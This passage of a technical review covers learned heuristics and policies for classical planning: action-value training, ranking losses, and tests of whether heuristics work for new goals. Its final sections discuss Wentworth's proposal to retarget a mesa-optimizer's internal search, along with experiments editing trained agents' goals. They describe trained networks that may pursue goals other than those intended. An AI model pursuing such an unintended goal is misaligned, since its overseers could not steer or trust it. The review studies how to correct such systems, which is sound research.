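The learned heuristic needed about one-thirtieth as many expansions as LAMA on the hand-designed levels, but it solved fewer of them and took fourteen times as long. Both ratios compare means over only the levels each method solved. The comparison excludes five further levels because they use a predicate that never appeared in training, so the network has no weights for it.

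### Learning action values from optimal plans

Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, return to supervised training and ask whether a network should estimate the value of a state or of an action. Without search, a planner that uses state values must run the network on every successor, while one that uses action values runs it once on the current state. Across three types of GNN, using action values was between 4 and 18 times faster on average.

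The networks also generalized very badly at first. Suppose three blocks are on the table and the goal is on(b1, b2). The optimal plan picks up b1 and stacks it on b2, so the training example is "pick up b1, cost 2". Picking up b2 or b3 would bring the total cost to 4, but the optimal plan contains neither action. A network that returns 2 for all three blocks therefore fits the example perfectly, but its values don't show which block to pick up. Müller and colleagues found that their networks predicted the costs of the planner's actions well but gave nearly the same values to the other actions.

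They fixed it by adding a penalty for each action aᵢ that the planner did not take:

max{0, B − Q(s, aᵢ)}

In the simpler version, B = h*(s) + 1, so picking up b2 or b3 must cost at least 3. A second version raises B further when the admissible heuristic LM-cut shows that the action must cost more. If two actions are equally good, the penalty wrongly makes one look worse, but the policy stays optimal because the planner's action still ranks first.

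On Ferry, with the relational GNN, plain action values stopped working at instances of size 30, while corrected action values reached the maximum size of 100. On the competition's test instances in seven domains, the corrected networks averaged 59.7% coverage within a one-minute limit, compared with 27.0% for state values and 54.9% for a version of LAMA that stops at its first plan.

Over the same seven domains, the network that Aichmüller and colleagues trained by search averaged 58% when run without search, although with a longer limit, so neither source of training data is clearly better. Müller and colleagues used the same broad type of network and solved 38% of Rovers and 67% of Satellite, compared with 24% and 61%. Different training closed part of the gap to LAMA, so the limits of message passing cannot account for all of it.

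*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* combines action selection with a short search at every step. The planner looks ahead breadth-first and discards any state that contains no new atom. A network then chooses among the remaining states, which may be several actions away. With 488 blocks there are 237,656 possible *on* atoms, so even this search is slow. A faster version ignores one of the two blocks when checking whether an *on* atom is new, which leaves 976 possibilities. It keeps goal atoms exact so the lookahead can still detect them. The resulting policies outperformed LAMA and earlier learned methods on the competition benchmark.

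### Domains the network has never seen

All of these networks were trained on the predicates and action schemas of their domain. A few researchers have tried to transfer guidance to problems with different rules.

The narrowest case is transfer to new move rules, with the goal and the size of the puzzle fixed. *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems* (Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli, 2024) used a 15-puzzle in which each square has its own set of permitted moves, including diagonal ones. The network receives the list of permitted moves along with the state. On 500 sets of rules not used in training, its estimates explained 98% of the variance in the true distances, compared with 46% for a network without the list.

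Chen and colleagues tested whether GOOSE transfers to new domains by training it on competition problems from 1998 to 2018, leaving out the eight domains used for testing. On 608 test instances with ten minutes each, blind search solved 78 and h-FF solved 285. Using a graph with a node for every action, GOOSE solved 182, compared with 200 after training on each test domain separately. With the lifted graph, it solved 47, compared with 371 after training on each test domain. In some domains, counting the true atoms of each predicate in the lifted graph is enough to compute the distance to the goal, but knowing how to do this in one domain is probably useless in another.

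In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) train a policy that takes the domain description as an input and chooses actions without search. The network receives the roles of predicates and actions, such as which actions require a predicate and which make it true, but not their names. It also receives direct links from each action to the actions it makes possible. Picking up a ball makes it possible to drop it, just as boarding a lift makes it possible to get off, so experience with one domain might help in the other.

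Each policy was trained on seven of the eight domains and tested on the one left out, with each domain left out in turn. The table shows the percentage of test instances solved. The last column gives the average for the policies that had the domain in their training set.

| Domain | Random actions | Domain not in training | Domain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitall | 6.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 |
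| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 23.0 | 74.6 |
| Rovers | 5.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 19.0 | 61.9 |
| Grid | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 |
| Logistics | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Average | 3.3 | 22.6 | 58.3 |

Without the links between actions and some related information about the goal, the average on unseen domains was only 0.6%. A control network that identified predicates by name solved nothing outside its training domains. The comparison with random actions matters because the program that runs the policy avoids repeating states, and that alone can be enough to solve small problems. Random actions solved 88.3% of small Miconic instances, while the trained policy solved only 36.3%.

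Coverage on unseen domains was by far the highest in Visitall, where an agent has to visit every cell of a grid and few choices are fatal. Gripper and Miconic both involve picking things up and dropping them off, yet coverage on Gripper was only 6%. In Logistics, loading a truck and loading an airplane have the same preconditions and effects apart from the type of vehicle, so a network that ignores names may not tell them apart, even when only one brings the package closer to its destination. The policies did no better on Logistics after training on it, which suggests that the problem lies in the representation rather than the transfer.

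## Testing whether a heuristic works for new goals

The 2023 competition benchmark cannot show whether a heuristic performs poorly on new goals, because its test instances change the start, the goal and the number of objects together. If a Blocksworld heuristic trained on at most 29 blocks fails on an instance with 200, the cause may be the unfamiliar towers, the number of blocks, or both. Separating these causes requires a set of test problems built for that purpose.

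### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a network has trained on seven-block problems whose goals always describe complete towers. Four test sets separate the possible causes of failure:

| Test set | What differs from training | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| New starts | the initial state | a goal from the training set |
| New goals of the trained kind | which towers to build | a different set of complete towers |
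| New kinds of goal | the number of atoms, or the predicates | on(b3, b5) alone, or clear(b4) |
| More objects | the number of blocks | complete towers of 14 blocks |

If the search needs about 30 expansions with new starts and with new towers, but 900 when the goal is a single `on` atom, the problem is the kind of goal, and training on larger instances is unlikely to help. Adding blocks always changes the goal too, so the 14-block results should be compared with the results for new towers, not those for new starts.

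The test sets also need to be equally hard. A goal with one atom is usually closer than a goal with seven, so a network could seem to handle it well only because the plans are short. On small problems, a program can compute every true distance by searching backward from all the goal states. The seven-block task in *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (Bettker, Minini and colleagues, 2022) has only 65,990 reachable states. With the true distances, a tester can give every seven-block set the same mix of easy and hard problems and leave out goals that no plan can reach.

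Goals such as holding(b4), whose predicate never appeared in a training goal, belong in a separate test set, because training never adjusted the network's weights for that predicate.

In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies: On Validation Instances and Scaling Behavior* (2025), Timo Gros, Müller and colleagues describe a test of how instance size affects coverage. They generate new instances at each size until the estimate of coverage is precise enough, then move to the next size. Müller and colleagues later used this test with a margin of 10 percentage points and 90% confidence, which takes about 70 instances per size if the true coverage is 50%. The competition set has few instances of any one size and large gaps between sizes, so the measured coverage at a given size is usually 0% or 100%. The new test showed the coverage of a Blocksworld policy falling gradually as blocks were added.

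### Baselines

Running blind search on the test problems shows how many can be solved without a heuristic. Some of DeepCubeAg's random goals, for instance, were very easy. In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023), breadth-first search solved 63% of Spanner problems and 32% of Elevators problems within five seconds. A* with one of the paper's trained networks solved 36% of the Elevators problems, so the network barely helped.

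The goal-count heuristic counts the goal atoms that are not yet true, so it adapts to any new goal without training. A network that does no better may have learned only to count. Goal counting is a surprisingly strong baseline. On ten domains, Bettker and colleagues found that it solved 70% of tasks, while a network trained in the usual way solved 42% and their best network solved 73%.

Searching for the new goals with the old-goal heuristic shows whether those goals are different enough to be a real test. If the old-goal heuristic does as well as the new one, the goals are too similar. For a goal-conditioned network, the equivalent check is to keep giving it the old goal as input while the search tests for the new one.

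Comparing a learned heuristic with a relaxation heuristic such as h-FF shows whether the network was worth training, since a network can adapt correctly to new goals and still perform worse than h-FF.

The most direct way to test whether the network uses the goal is to give it the goal of another problem with the same blocks, while the search still tests for the real goal. Everything else stays the same, including the time each evaluation takes. If the number of expansions barely rises, the network's estimates depend little on the goal. The substitute goal should be well formed and have the same number of atoms as the real one, because a malformed input could disrupt the network for other reasons.

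A quicker version of the test needs no search and compares the estimates for one state under different goals. If b3 is on b2 and b2 is on b1, the goals on(b3, b2), on(b2, b3) and on(b1, b2) have true costs of 0, 4 and 6. A network that ignores the goal gives the same estimate for all three.

### What the measures show

Coverage matters most to a user, but it cannot distinguish two heuristics that both solve every problem or both solve none. Expansion counts can, but researchers often average them over only the problems that every method solved, which is misleading because it leaves out the hard ones.

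Bettker and colleagues' best network averaged 881 expansions on such problems and h-FF averaged 1,810, yet h-FF solved 85% of all tasks and the network 73%. The network was slower to evaluate, which explains part of the gap. But when Bettker and colleagues limited h-FF to the same number of expansions as the network, it still solved 81%. On many of the problems missing from the average, h-FF must have given better guidance. (The comparison also favors h-FF in another way, because the benchmark consists of variations on tasks that h-FF had already solved.)

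Average plan length has the same weakness. In the competition tests by Müller and colleagues, plans averaged 60 steps with state values and 107 with corrected action values. The longer average reflects harder problems, since the corrected networks solved more than twice as many instances.

The more practical method on a given machine is the one with the shorter total running time, including the time spent building any table or doing any training required for each goal.

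Rank correlation measures how well the order of the estimates matches the order of the true costs, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. Computing it requires a sample of states with known distances, but no search. The tester should compute it separately for each goal. If the tester pools all goals, a network that has learned only that tower goals are far away and single-atom goals are near will get a high score, even if it cannot rank states by their distance to a particular goal.

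Even a correct calculation predicts search effort only roughly. Bettker and colleagues compared networks trained on different samples of states. For one sample, the correlation was 0.30 and the network needed 257 expansions. For another, the correlation was lower, at 0.24, but the network needed only 177.

### When the scale of the estimates matters

Greedy best-first search uses only the order of the estimates, so doubling all of them doesn't change the search. In *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, Hao, Trevizan and colleagues (2024) state as a lemma that two heuristics that order the states the same way produce the same search, as long as ties are broken the same way.

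In A*, doubling h changes f from g + h to g + 2h. The search becomes weighted A* with w = 2, which has a weaker guarantee on plan cost.

A network may order the states correctly for a new goal but get the scale wrong. If all its estimates for single-atom goals are double the true cost, the rank correlation is still perfect and greedy search is unaffected, but A* may return worse plans. If they are all half the true cost, A* will usually expand more states. The ratio of estimated to true cost shows the error. If that ratio is roughly the same for all goals of one kind, dividing the estimates by it corrects them. This will not work if the ratio varies between states in the same search, because the order may then be wrong too.

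### Training for order instead of cost

Most learned heuristics are trained to match true costs, usually by minimizing the squared error. Chrestien and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target. They call a search strictly optimally efficient if it expands only states on the optimal path it returns. This happens exactly when, at every step, the open state on that path has a strictly lower f than every other open state, whatever the actual values are.

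Their argument against squared error has several parts:

- **States off the path.** Training data usually come from optimal plans. A network can fit every state on a plan perfectly and still give a much lower estimate to a neighboring state that leads nowhere. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* makes the same point. Müller and colleagues' networks had a similar fault when they gave every action nearly the same value.
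- **Ties.** Suppose an agent on a 5 × 5 grid has to get from one corner to the opposite one, moving only left or down. There are 70 shortest paths, and with exact distances every cell has f = 8. A* may then expand many unnecessary cells, depending on how it breaks ties.
- **Dead ends.** The true cost of a dead end is infinite, which a network cannot be trained to output. A ranking only requires it to come after the states on the path.

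Even exact distances can lead greedy search to a suboptimal route when actions have different costs. In one example, a route through B costs 8 + 3 = 11 and a route through C and D costs 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. Greedy search chooses B because the remaining cost from B is 3, compared with 8 from C.

Chrestien and colleagues train on pairs of states that are open at the same time. For a state s on the optimal path and a state t off it, the loss is

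log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(t)))

If f(s) = 10 and f(t) = 12, the order is right and the loss is 0.13. If the values are swapped, the loss is 2.13. For greedy search, h replaces f. An earlier version of the method, in *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\** (Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues, 2022), was stricter. It compared every state on the path with every state off it, even if the two were never on the open list at the same time.

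They trained the same networks with each loss and measured the percentage of test problems solved. The table shows five of their 16 test sets:

| Test set | A*, trained on cost | A*, ranking for greedy search | A*, ranking for A* | Greedy, trained on cost | Greedy, ranking for greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 36 | 85 | 91 | 76 | 85 |
| Spanner | 84 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51 | 69 | 76 | 51 | 71 |
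| Maze, 60 × 60 | 32 | 37 | 49 | 34 | 48 |
| Sliding tiles, 7 × 7 | 32 | 35 | 39 | 32 | 36 |

On all 16 sets, the search solved at least as many problems with the ranking designed for it as with a heuristic trained on cost. Using a ranking designed for a different search could greatly increase the number of expansions. On Spanner, A* averaged 55 expansions with the ranking for A* and 546 with the ranking for greedy search.

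Both the change of training target and the extra training data contributed to the improvement. Ranking also uses states next to the optimal path, while the cost training used only states on it. To separate the two effects, Chrestien and colleagues also trained a ranking only on states from the path. With A*, it solved 75% of Elevators problems and 59% of the six-box Sokoban problems, between the results of the other two methods.

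These experiments do not directly test new goals. In the mazes, for example, the goal was always the lower-right corner, and the test varied the maze size.

### Later work on ranking

Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, had already found that ranking worked better than ordinary regression with hand-designed features. Hao and colleagues apply the idea to graph networks. They require only that each state on the plan rank ahead of its parent and its siblings, because the other comparisons follow by transitivity. For a plan of 20 actions with 10 successors per state, this takes 200 pairs, compared with 1,890 for Chrestien and colleagues' method.

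On the 900 competition test instances, GOOSE solved 345 when trained on cost, 389 with Chrestien and colleagues' ranking and 421 with Hao and colleagues' ranking. h-FF solved 430. Most of the improvement from cost training to Hao and colleagues' ranking came from larger problems. The number solved rose from 252 to 266 on the 300 easy instances and from 77 to 137 on the medium ones. The easy instances also have new goals, so this suggests that ranking mainly helped GOOSE solve larger problems.

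*Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) points out that a ranking loss treating each pair as a classification problem pushes the difference between the two values toward 1, even when a different gap would give the same order. Stating the order as constraints avoids this.

In *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning*, Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues (2024) rank actions instead of states. They argue that this is easier to learn because the ranking only has to be consistent within one state. That is enough for a policy, but best-first search also compares states from distant parts of the problem, which is where Aichmüller and colleagues' network lost coverage.

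Wang and Trevizan (2025), in *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning*, change the search to suit learned heuristics. Their planner chooses an action schema and then fills in its objects one at a time, so it can reject a whole group of actions without generating their successors. In total, it solved more problems than LAMA across the competition benchmark and a set of problems with very many actions.

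Training a heuristic to rank states compares them only within one search, so its values for different goals need not be comparable, and its value at the goal need not be zero. A program that has to choose the nearest of several goals, or reject a goal whose estimated cost is too high, still needs a heuristic that estimates cost.

### Choosing the training states and goals

Bettker and colleagues measured how much the choice of training states matters when the goal is fixed. They collected states by working backward from the goal in four ways, each time using 1% of the state space. The table gives the average number of expansions over seven small tasks, first with exact distances as training targets and then with distances estimated from the backward search.

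| How the states were collected | Expansions, exact distances | Expansions, estimated distances |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 133 | 257 |
| Depth-first search | 40 | 177 |
| Random walks | 29 | 61 |
| Short breadth-first search, then random walks | 28 | 56 |

On Blocksworld, the network trained on samples from breadth-first search needed 1,881 expansions, compared with 31 for the combined method. Its training targets were exact, but the sample was poor because breadth-first search collects only states near the goal.

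The estimated distances were often too high because random walks take detours. Bettker and colleagues limited the length of the walks, kept the lowest estimate when a state came up more than once, and passed lower estimates on to neighboring states. Together, these changes cut the average error of the training targets from 33.5 to 1.6.

Bettker and colleagues also replaced 20% of the sample with random states, all labeled as farther from the goal than any other state. This raised the network's average error over the whole state space from 3.6 to 7.4, but reduced expansions from 39 to 30. When they gave the random states labels between 1 and 5 instead, expansions rose to 3,232. The high labels probably keep the search near states that the network has learned well, although they did not test this explanation.

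A goal-conditioned network needs a varied sample of goals as well as states. If all the training goals come from short random walks, the sample will lack distant goals, just as the breadth-first search sample lacked distant states. The goals should also vary in their predicates and number of atoms. Otherwise the network may stop too early, as Ståhlberg and Geffner's did in Delivery after one package.

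### Choosing which version of the network to keep

Training produces a new version of the network after every pass through the data, and the version with the lowest training error may not be the best on larger problems. Researchers therefore choose a version by testing each one on validation instances, which are separate from the training and test instances.

Gros and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a version from the same training runs. The first judged each version by its prediction error and the second by its coverage, both on a fixed set of instances that were somewhat larger than the training instances. The third generated ten instances at each size and continued to larger sizes until coverage fell below 30%. The table shows the largest number of objects at which the chosen version still worked acceptably.

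| Domain | Fixed set, error | Fixed set, coverage | Growing set, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Rovers | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Visitall | 64 | 196 | 484 |

The growing set gave the best result in all nine domains tested, although validation took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on the fixed set. In Transport, the version chosen by prediction error reached only a third of the size, even though the same run had produced a better version.

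The same approach should work for goals. If the network must handle kinds of goals absent from its training, the validation set should also contain unfamiliar kinds. These must differ from the kinds in the final test, or the test will overstate how well the network generalizes. For example, a network trained on complete towers could be validated on goals with three atoms and tested on goals with one.

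### Finding the cause of a failure

The same poor coverage can have different causes. Hao and colleagues attribute the failures of all their networks on Floortile to the distance that information has to travel and to the many symmetric states. But Müller and colleagues overcame much of the difficulty by changing what their relational networks learned to predict. Their network using state values solved no Floortile instances, while the one using corrected action values worked on instances with about 60 objects.

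A useful check is to train the network on only the few states it gets wrong. If it still cannot fit them, the encoding probably omits a difference between them. If it can, the errors more likely come from the training data or the training target.

| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The network ignores the goal | Scrambling the goal hardly changes the number of expansions | Train on the same states with several different goals, so that the state alone cannot predict the cost |
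| The scale of the estimates drifts | Rank correlation stays high for each goal, but the ratio of estimated to true cost changes; greedy search works better than A* | Rescale the estimates, use greedy search, or train on a ranking designed for the search |
| The network cannot distinguish certain states | States with different true costs get the same estimate, even after training on those states alone | Mark which goal atoms are already true, add derived atoms, or use an encoding based on pairs of objects |
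| The goal is unreachable | Estimates stay finite while the search runs to its limit; an exhaustive search of a small version finds no plan | Rule out impossible goals with a pattern database, or include them in training with a high target cost |
| The training goals are too narrow | New goals of the trained kind work, but goals with fewer atoms or other predicates fail at the same size and true cost | Add the missing kinds of goals to training, and keep other kinds for validation |

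## What the planning case says about redirecting a search inside a trained network

A user can change a planner's goal by editing the problem file. A trained network may have no separate place for its goal, and if it plans at all, it uses machinery that nobody designed, so researchers would have to find the goal before they could change it. John Wentworth proposed finding and changing the goal this way in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The argument that followed was largely about where A* gets its heuristics.

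### Wentworth's proposal

In AI alignment, outer alignment means choosing a goal that a system should pursue. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that goal, rather than a different one that led to similar behavior in training. Wentworth's proposal addresses only inner alignment.

It makes two assumptions about the network. The network must contain a concept that would serve as a good goal, such as what the user intends, and it must have developed a general-purpose search process. The assumption about search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They argued that training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. With good enough tools for examining the network's internal workings, researchers would take three steps:

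1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that the concept becomes its goal.

Wentworth expected that researchers would have to repeat this during training, while the search was still forming, and express the goal in the network's own concepts. The proposal also leaves them to choose the right goal, and Wentworth did not consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligent system. Retargeting the search is still part of Wentworth's research program. *The Plan* (2025), an update, again ends with it, although the research it describes is about how concepts form.

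### What counts as general-purpose search

Wentworth's follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines a general-purpose search as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This is broader than what many readers of the proposal took "search" to mean, which was generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, without ever comparing complete plans.

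The free-hour rule is a heuristic that works just as well for planning a workout or a meeting. Wentworth concluded that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal, because the same few constraints limit most goals in an environment. Straight-line distance, another of Wentworth's examples, applies to a road trip between any two places.

However, only the rule for computing straight-line distance is independent of the goal. The estimates change with the destination, so a stored list of distances to Seattle doesn't help with a trip to Denver. A rule that covers every goal can also be weak, as straight-line distance was on Goldberg and Harrelson's road networks. Their landmark distances also worked for any destination, and they support Wentworth's claim better than the road-trip example does. But they support it only for maps, because tables of landmark distances are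 weak in puzzles and most planning domains.

The definition covers only inputs and outputs. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that it seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which doesn't involve weighing alternatives. The definition also includes a general policy that solves any Blocksworld instance without search. A researcher looking for a search process inside that policy would find nothing resembling A*, even though the policy accepts new goals.

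### The exchange with Rohin Shah

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah doubted that the systems that matter would contain a retargetable search. When another commenter, Evan Murphy, asked why, Shah replied that the assumption is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, that the arguments for it are weak, and that search is inefficient compared with heuristics. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work is in generating those plans, and changing how the network chooses among them may achieve little.

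Wentworth asked whether Shah was thinking only of brute-force search, and pointed to A*. Shah replied that retargeting would not work well on A* either, because its heuristics are specific to the setting and the goal. Developers would have to change both the goal specification and the heuristic. Shah expected heuristics to become even more specialized in more powerful systems. Pattern databases fit Shah's description of A* heuristics well, since replacing the goal atoms takes a moment but rebuilding the table may take an hour.

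Wentworth answered that relaxation generates heuristics automatically, and that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. Planners such as FF show that automatic generation is possible, since users change only the goal atoms and the program computes the new estimates. But those estimates do not always help. In the Spanner domain, relaxation guided the search no better than using no heuristic.

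Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, A* is a subroutine, and other parts of the AI choose its problem and heuristic, so most of the alignment work would concern those parts. In the other, the whole AI is an A* search with one built-in goal. Shah asked why gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, would not fill such a system with heuristics specific to that goal.

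DeepCubeA shows that training can produce a network that doesn't separate the goal from what it learned about the problem, although its search was hand-written. The network was trained toward the solved cube, and nothing in that training rewarded it for keeping the goal separate from its knowledge of the cube.

Wentworth had been imagining roughly the system with a subroutine, but with the search generating its own heuristics and most of its own subgoals. Shah had also asked whether someone able to edit an adult human's brain could retarget that person's search, and expected not. Wentworth expected that the answer was basically yes, because people take on all sorts of unfamiliar jobs and work out how to do them, but added that most people seldom use this ability and mostly follow habits.

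Shah still did not see which part developers would edit, since something in such a system already decides what to search for at each moment. If developers could replace that part with a fixed goal without crippling the system, Shah asked, why would training not already have replaced it with a fixed concept of reward? Wentworth answered that a search calls itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it looks for routes to San Francisco and Sacramento, so it has to accept many different goals. Retargeting would fix only the outermost goal, and the search could still use other subgoals.

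This changed Shah's view of part of the problem. Shah granted that a trained network could plausibly have this structure, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. The argument about goal-specific heuristics did not clearly apply to a search that calls itself. But Shah was unsure where such a network's concepts would be, and still expected trained systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

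Recursion explains why a network might have a goal input, but it does not guarantee good guidance for a goal someone else chooses, because the network was trained on subgoals that were useful for its original task. Ståhlberg and Geffner's networks for the Delivery domain had a working goal input, but they stopped after one package because their training had included almost no goals with two.

### Stockfish and the cost of generality

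Another commenter on the proposal used the chess program Stockfish to argue that the best search programs cannot be retargetable. Stockfish's search could in principle pursue any goal, but its heuristics estimate only the chance of winning. Those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process. A retargeted AI would therefore lose to rivals that kept their specialized heuristics.

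In reply, one commenter argued that an AI needs to generalize well to count as generally intelligent, and that an inefficient retargeted system could still be good enough if developers retargeted all the relevant AIs. The critic thought that even moderate competition would make the inefficiency matter, because heuristics can multiply the speed of a search. Murphy suggested that finding the search could help even if nobody could retarget it, because developers who could read its goal could restart training and adjust the training process until the right goal emerged.

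On Rubik's Cube, specializing a heuristic to the environment seems to matter more than specializing it to the goal. DeepCubeAg, which trained on the cube with many goals, did far better than Fast Downward's general-purpose heuristics on random goals, and only slightly worse than the network trained for one goal. This favors Wentworth's view that much of what makes a heuristic good is shared between goals. But the cube's goals are all patterns of stickers, so the result may not extend to goals that call for quite different play, such as winning at chess and collecting pawns.

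Other replies discussed whether training would produce a general search at all. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that it would not, commented on Wentworth's follow-up that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics was a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks. Vendrov thought recursion strengthened the case only for recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves, and not for transformers, the design behind most language models. Thane Ruthenis added that the world favors general search because agents keep meeting problems whose answers they could not have memorized. Wentworth agreed that the original argument had left this out.

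### Changing the goal in four planning designs

The four planning designs differ in how many of their parts encode the goal. Someone who knows the program can adapt any of the four designs to a new goal, but changing the goal test alone is rarely enough.

| Design | What has to change for a new goal | What happens if only the goal test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Table for one goal, used by A* | the goal test, every table entry and perhaps the choice of patterns | the search heads for the old goal while checking for the new one |
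| Heuristic generator, used by A* | the goal that the test and the generator read | the same, if the generator has its own copy of the goal |
| Goal-conditioned network, used by A* | the goal test and the network's goal input | the same, until the input changes too |
| General policy without search | the goal input, or the weights if there is no such input | the actions stay the same, and only the stopping point can change |

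If the heuristic is a table built for one goal, researchers could complete all three of Wentworth's steps and still have a system that searches in the wrong direction. A* often recovers, as it did in the corridor after searching 50 useless cells, but a system that has to act before its search finishes may not. Suppose the corridor search can expand only 20 cells before the agent has to move. It expands cells 50 to 69, and the most promising cell it has found is cell 70. An agent that heads there is walking toward the old goal, even though its goal test contains the new one. Rebuilding the table fixes this. If a network replaces the table, as in DeepCubeA, the network has to be retrained.

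A generator comes closest to what Wentworth describes. In an ordinary planner, the goal test and the generator read the same problem file, so one edit changes both. A trained network might store the goal in two places, and changing only one would have the same result as using an outdated table.

The goal-conditioned network needs no new training as long as the new goal resembles those it was trained on. But it limits how an editor can describe the goal. For example, DeepCubeAg's input cannot directly express that a condition must be false.

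A policy may be easy to redirect even if it has no search process to find. Aichmüller and colleagues' network needed no search in Blocksworld, and its user could change the goal by replacing the goal links in its input. Retargeting therefore does not require a search loop, and DeepCubeA shows that having a search loop is not sufficient for it.

If a policy has no goal input, changing the goal test can appear to redirect it even though its behavior is unchanged. Suppose a policy trained to reach cell 100 of a corridor always walks right, and the agent starts between cells 40 and 60. If the new goal is cell 60, the edit looks successful because the test stops the agent when it gets there. But the agent would never reach a new goal at cell 40. Tests of a retargeted system should therefore include goals that require moving away from the old one.

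### Attempts to redirect trained agents

The clearest success so far involves a network with a goal input. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked with a simulated robot that follows written instructions, such as picking up the bowl on the stove and putting it on a plate. They left the instruction unchanged and edited the network's internal representation of one word, replacing features of "stove" with features of "wooden cabinet". The robot then picked up the bowl from the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs. Replacing the same number of random features never had this effect in that scene.

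Whether the edit worked depended on how far the network had processed the instruction. With a simpler method that replaced the word's whole internal state, edits to an object's location worked up to layer 6 of 18 (counting from layer 0), while edits to which object the robot should pick up worked only up to layer 2. Also editing the rest of the instruction and the camera images extended this to layer 13. By the middle layers, information about the goal had apparently spread beyond the goal word, much as it spreads between objects in a graph neural network.

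The robot could already do the second task when given the matching instruction, so the edit selected an existing ability. Perales Valdes and Garg also had to choose scenes where the goal mattered. In one set of tasks, the robot succeeded in 61 of 100 runs with no instruction.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) directly tests Wentworth's proposal on an agent with no goal input. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, had learned to play Craftax, a game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Simple classifiers could predict its next achievement from its internal activity, but similar classifiers did just as well using only what the agent could see. Steering the agent with the directions the first classifiers had learned did not change its goals.

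Changing the weights worked better. The experiment trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the copy's performance. But each new goal required 50 million further steps of training, so this resembles building a new table more than retargeting a search. The post concludes that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, and reports no sign of long-term planning that could serve an arbitrary goal.

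Other networks do learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent trained by trial and error on Sokoban forms plans internally, and that editing these plans changes what it does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network stores future moves in grids of numbers that match the board's squares. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative values at walls make it abandon blocked routes. When the researchers cleared 37 of the grids that hold paths, the share of levels solved fell by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% when they cleared the 37 grids that do not.

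Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer, but its goal is in several places. The target squares are visible on the board, so moving them redirects the search without any editing of the network. The rule that boxes belong on targets is in the weights that start and extend the paths. Shorter paths usually win because their growing segments meet sooner. The preference for them is not stored as a value anywhere, even though training penalized every step. There is no single goal to replace, and the researcher who ran the Craftax experiment considers retargeting infeasible in this environment.

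Finding the search may be harder still in language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that some models showed strong signs of containing information about future text but did not use it to produce that text. Whether a model used the information depended on its size and architecture.

### Where the analogy is weak

A trained network may lack the labeled goal input that planners have. In the robot experiment, the instruction contained a word for the goal, so the edit could start there. If a network was trained toward a single objective, the goal never varied, so training did not require the network to represent it separately. Researchers might find a heuristic in such a network but nothing that corresponds to the goal atoms.

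Planners also have a complete model of their actions, which delete relaxation requires. The Sokoban network has only parts of such a model, built into the weights that extend its paths. A network could still learn to relax problems, but h-FF is not evidence that training produces anything similar.

The goal-conditioned planners that succeeded had trained on many different goals. A network trained toward one objective may have practiced only the subgoals that served it. Language models are closer to the planners in this respect, and *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* suggests that their training text may have taught them goals about anything developers would want. But a network that accepts a new goal may still not pursue it efficiently. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that headed for places it represented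 internally as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led straight there.

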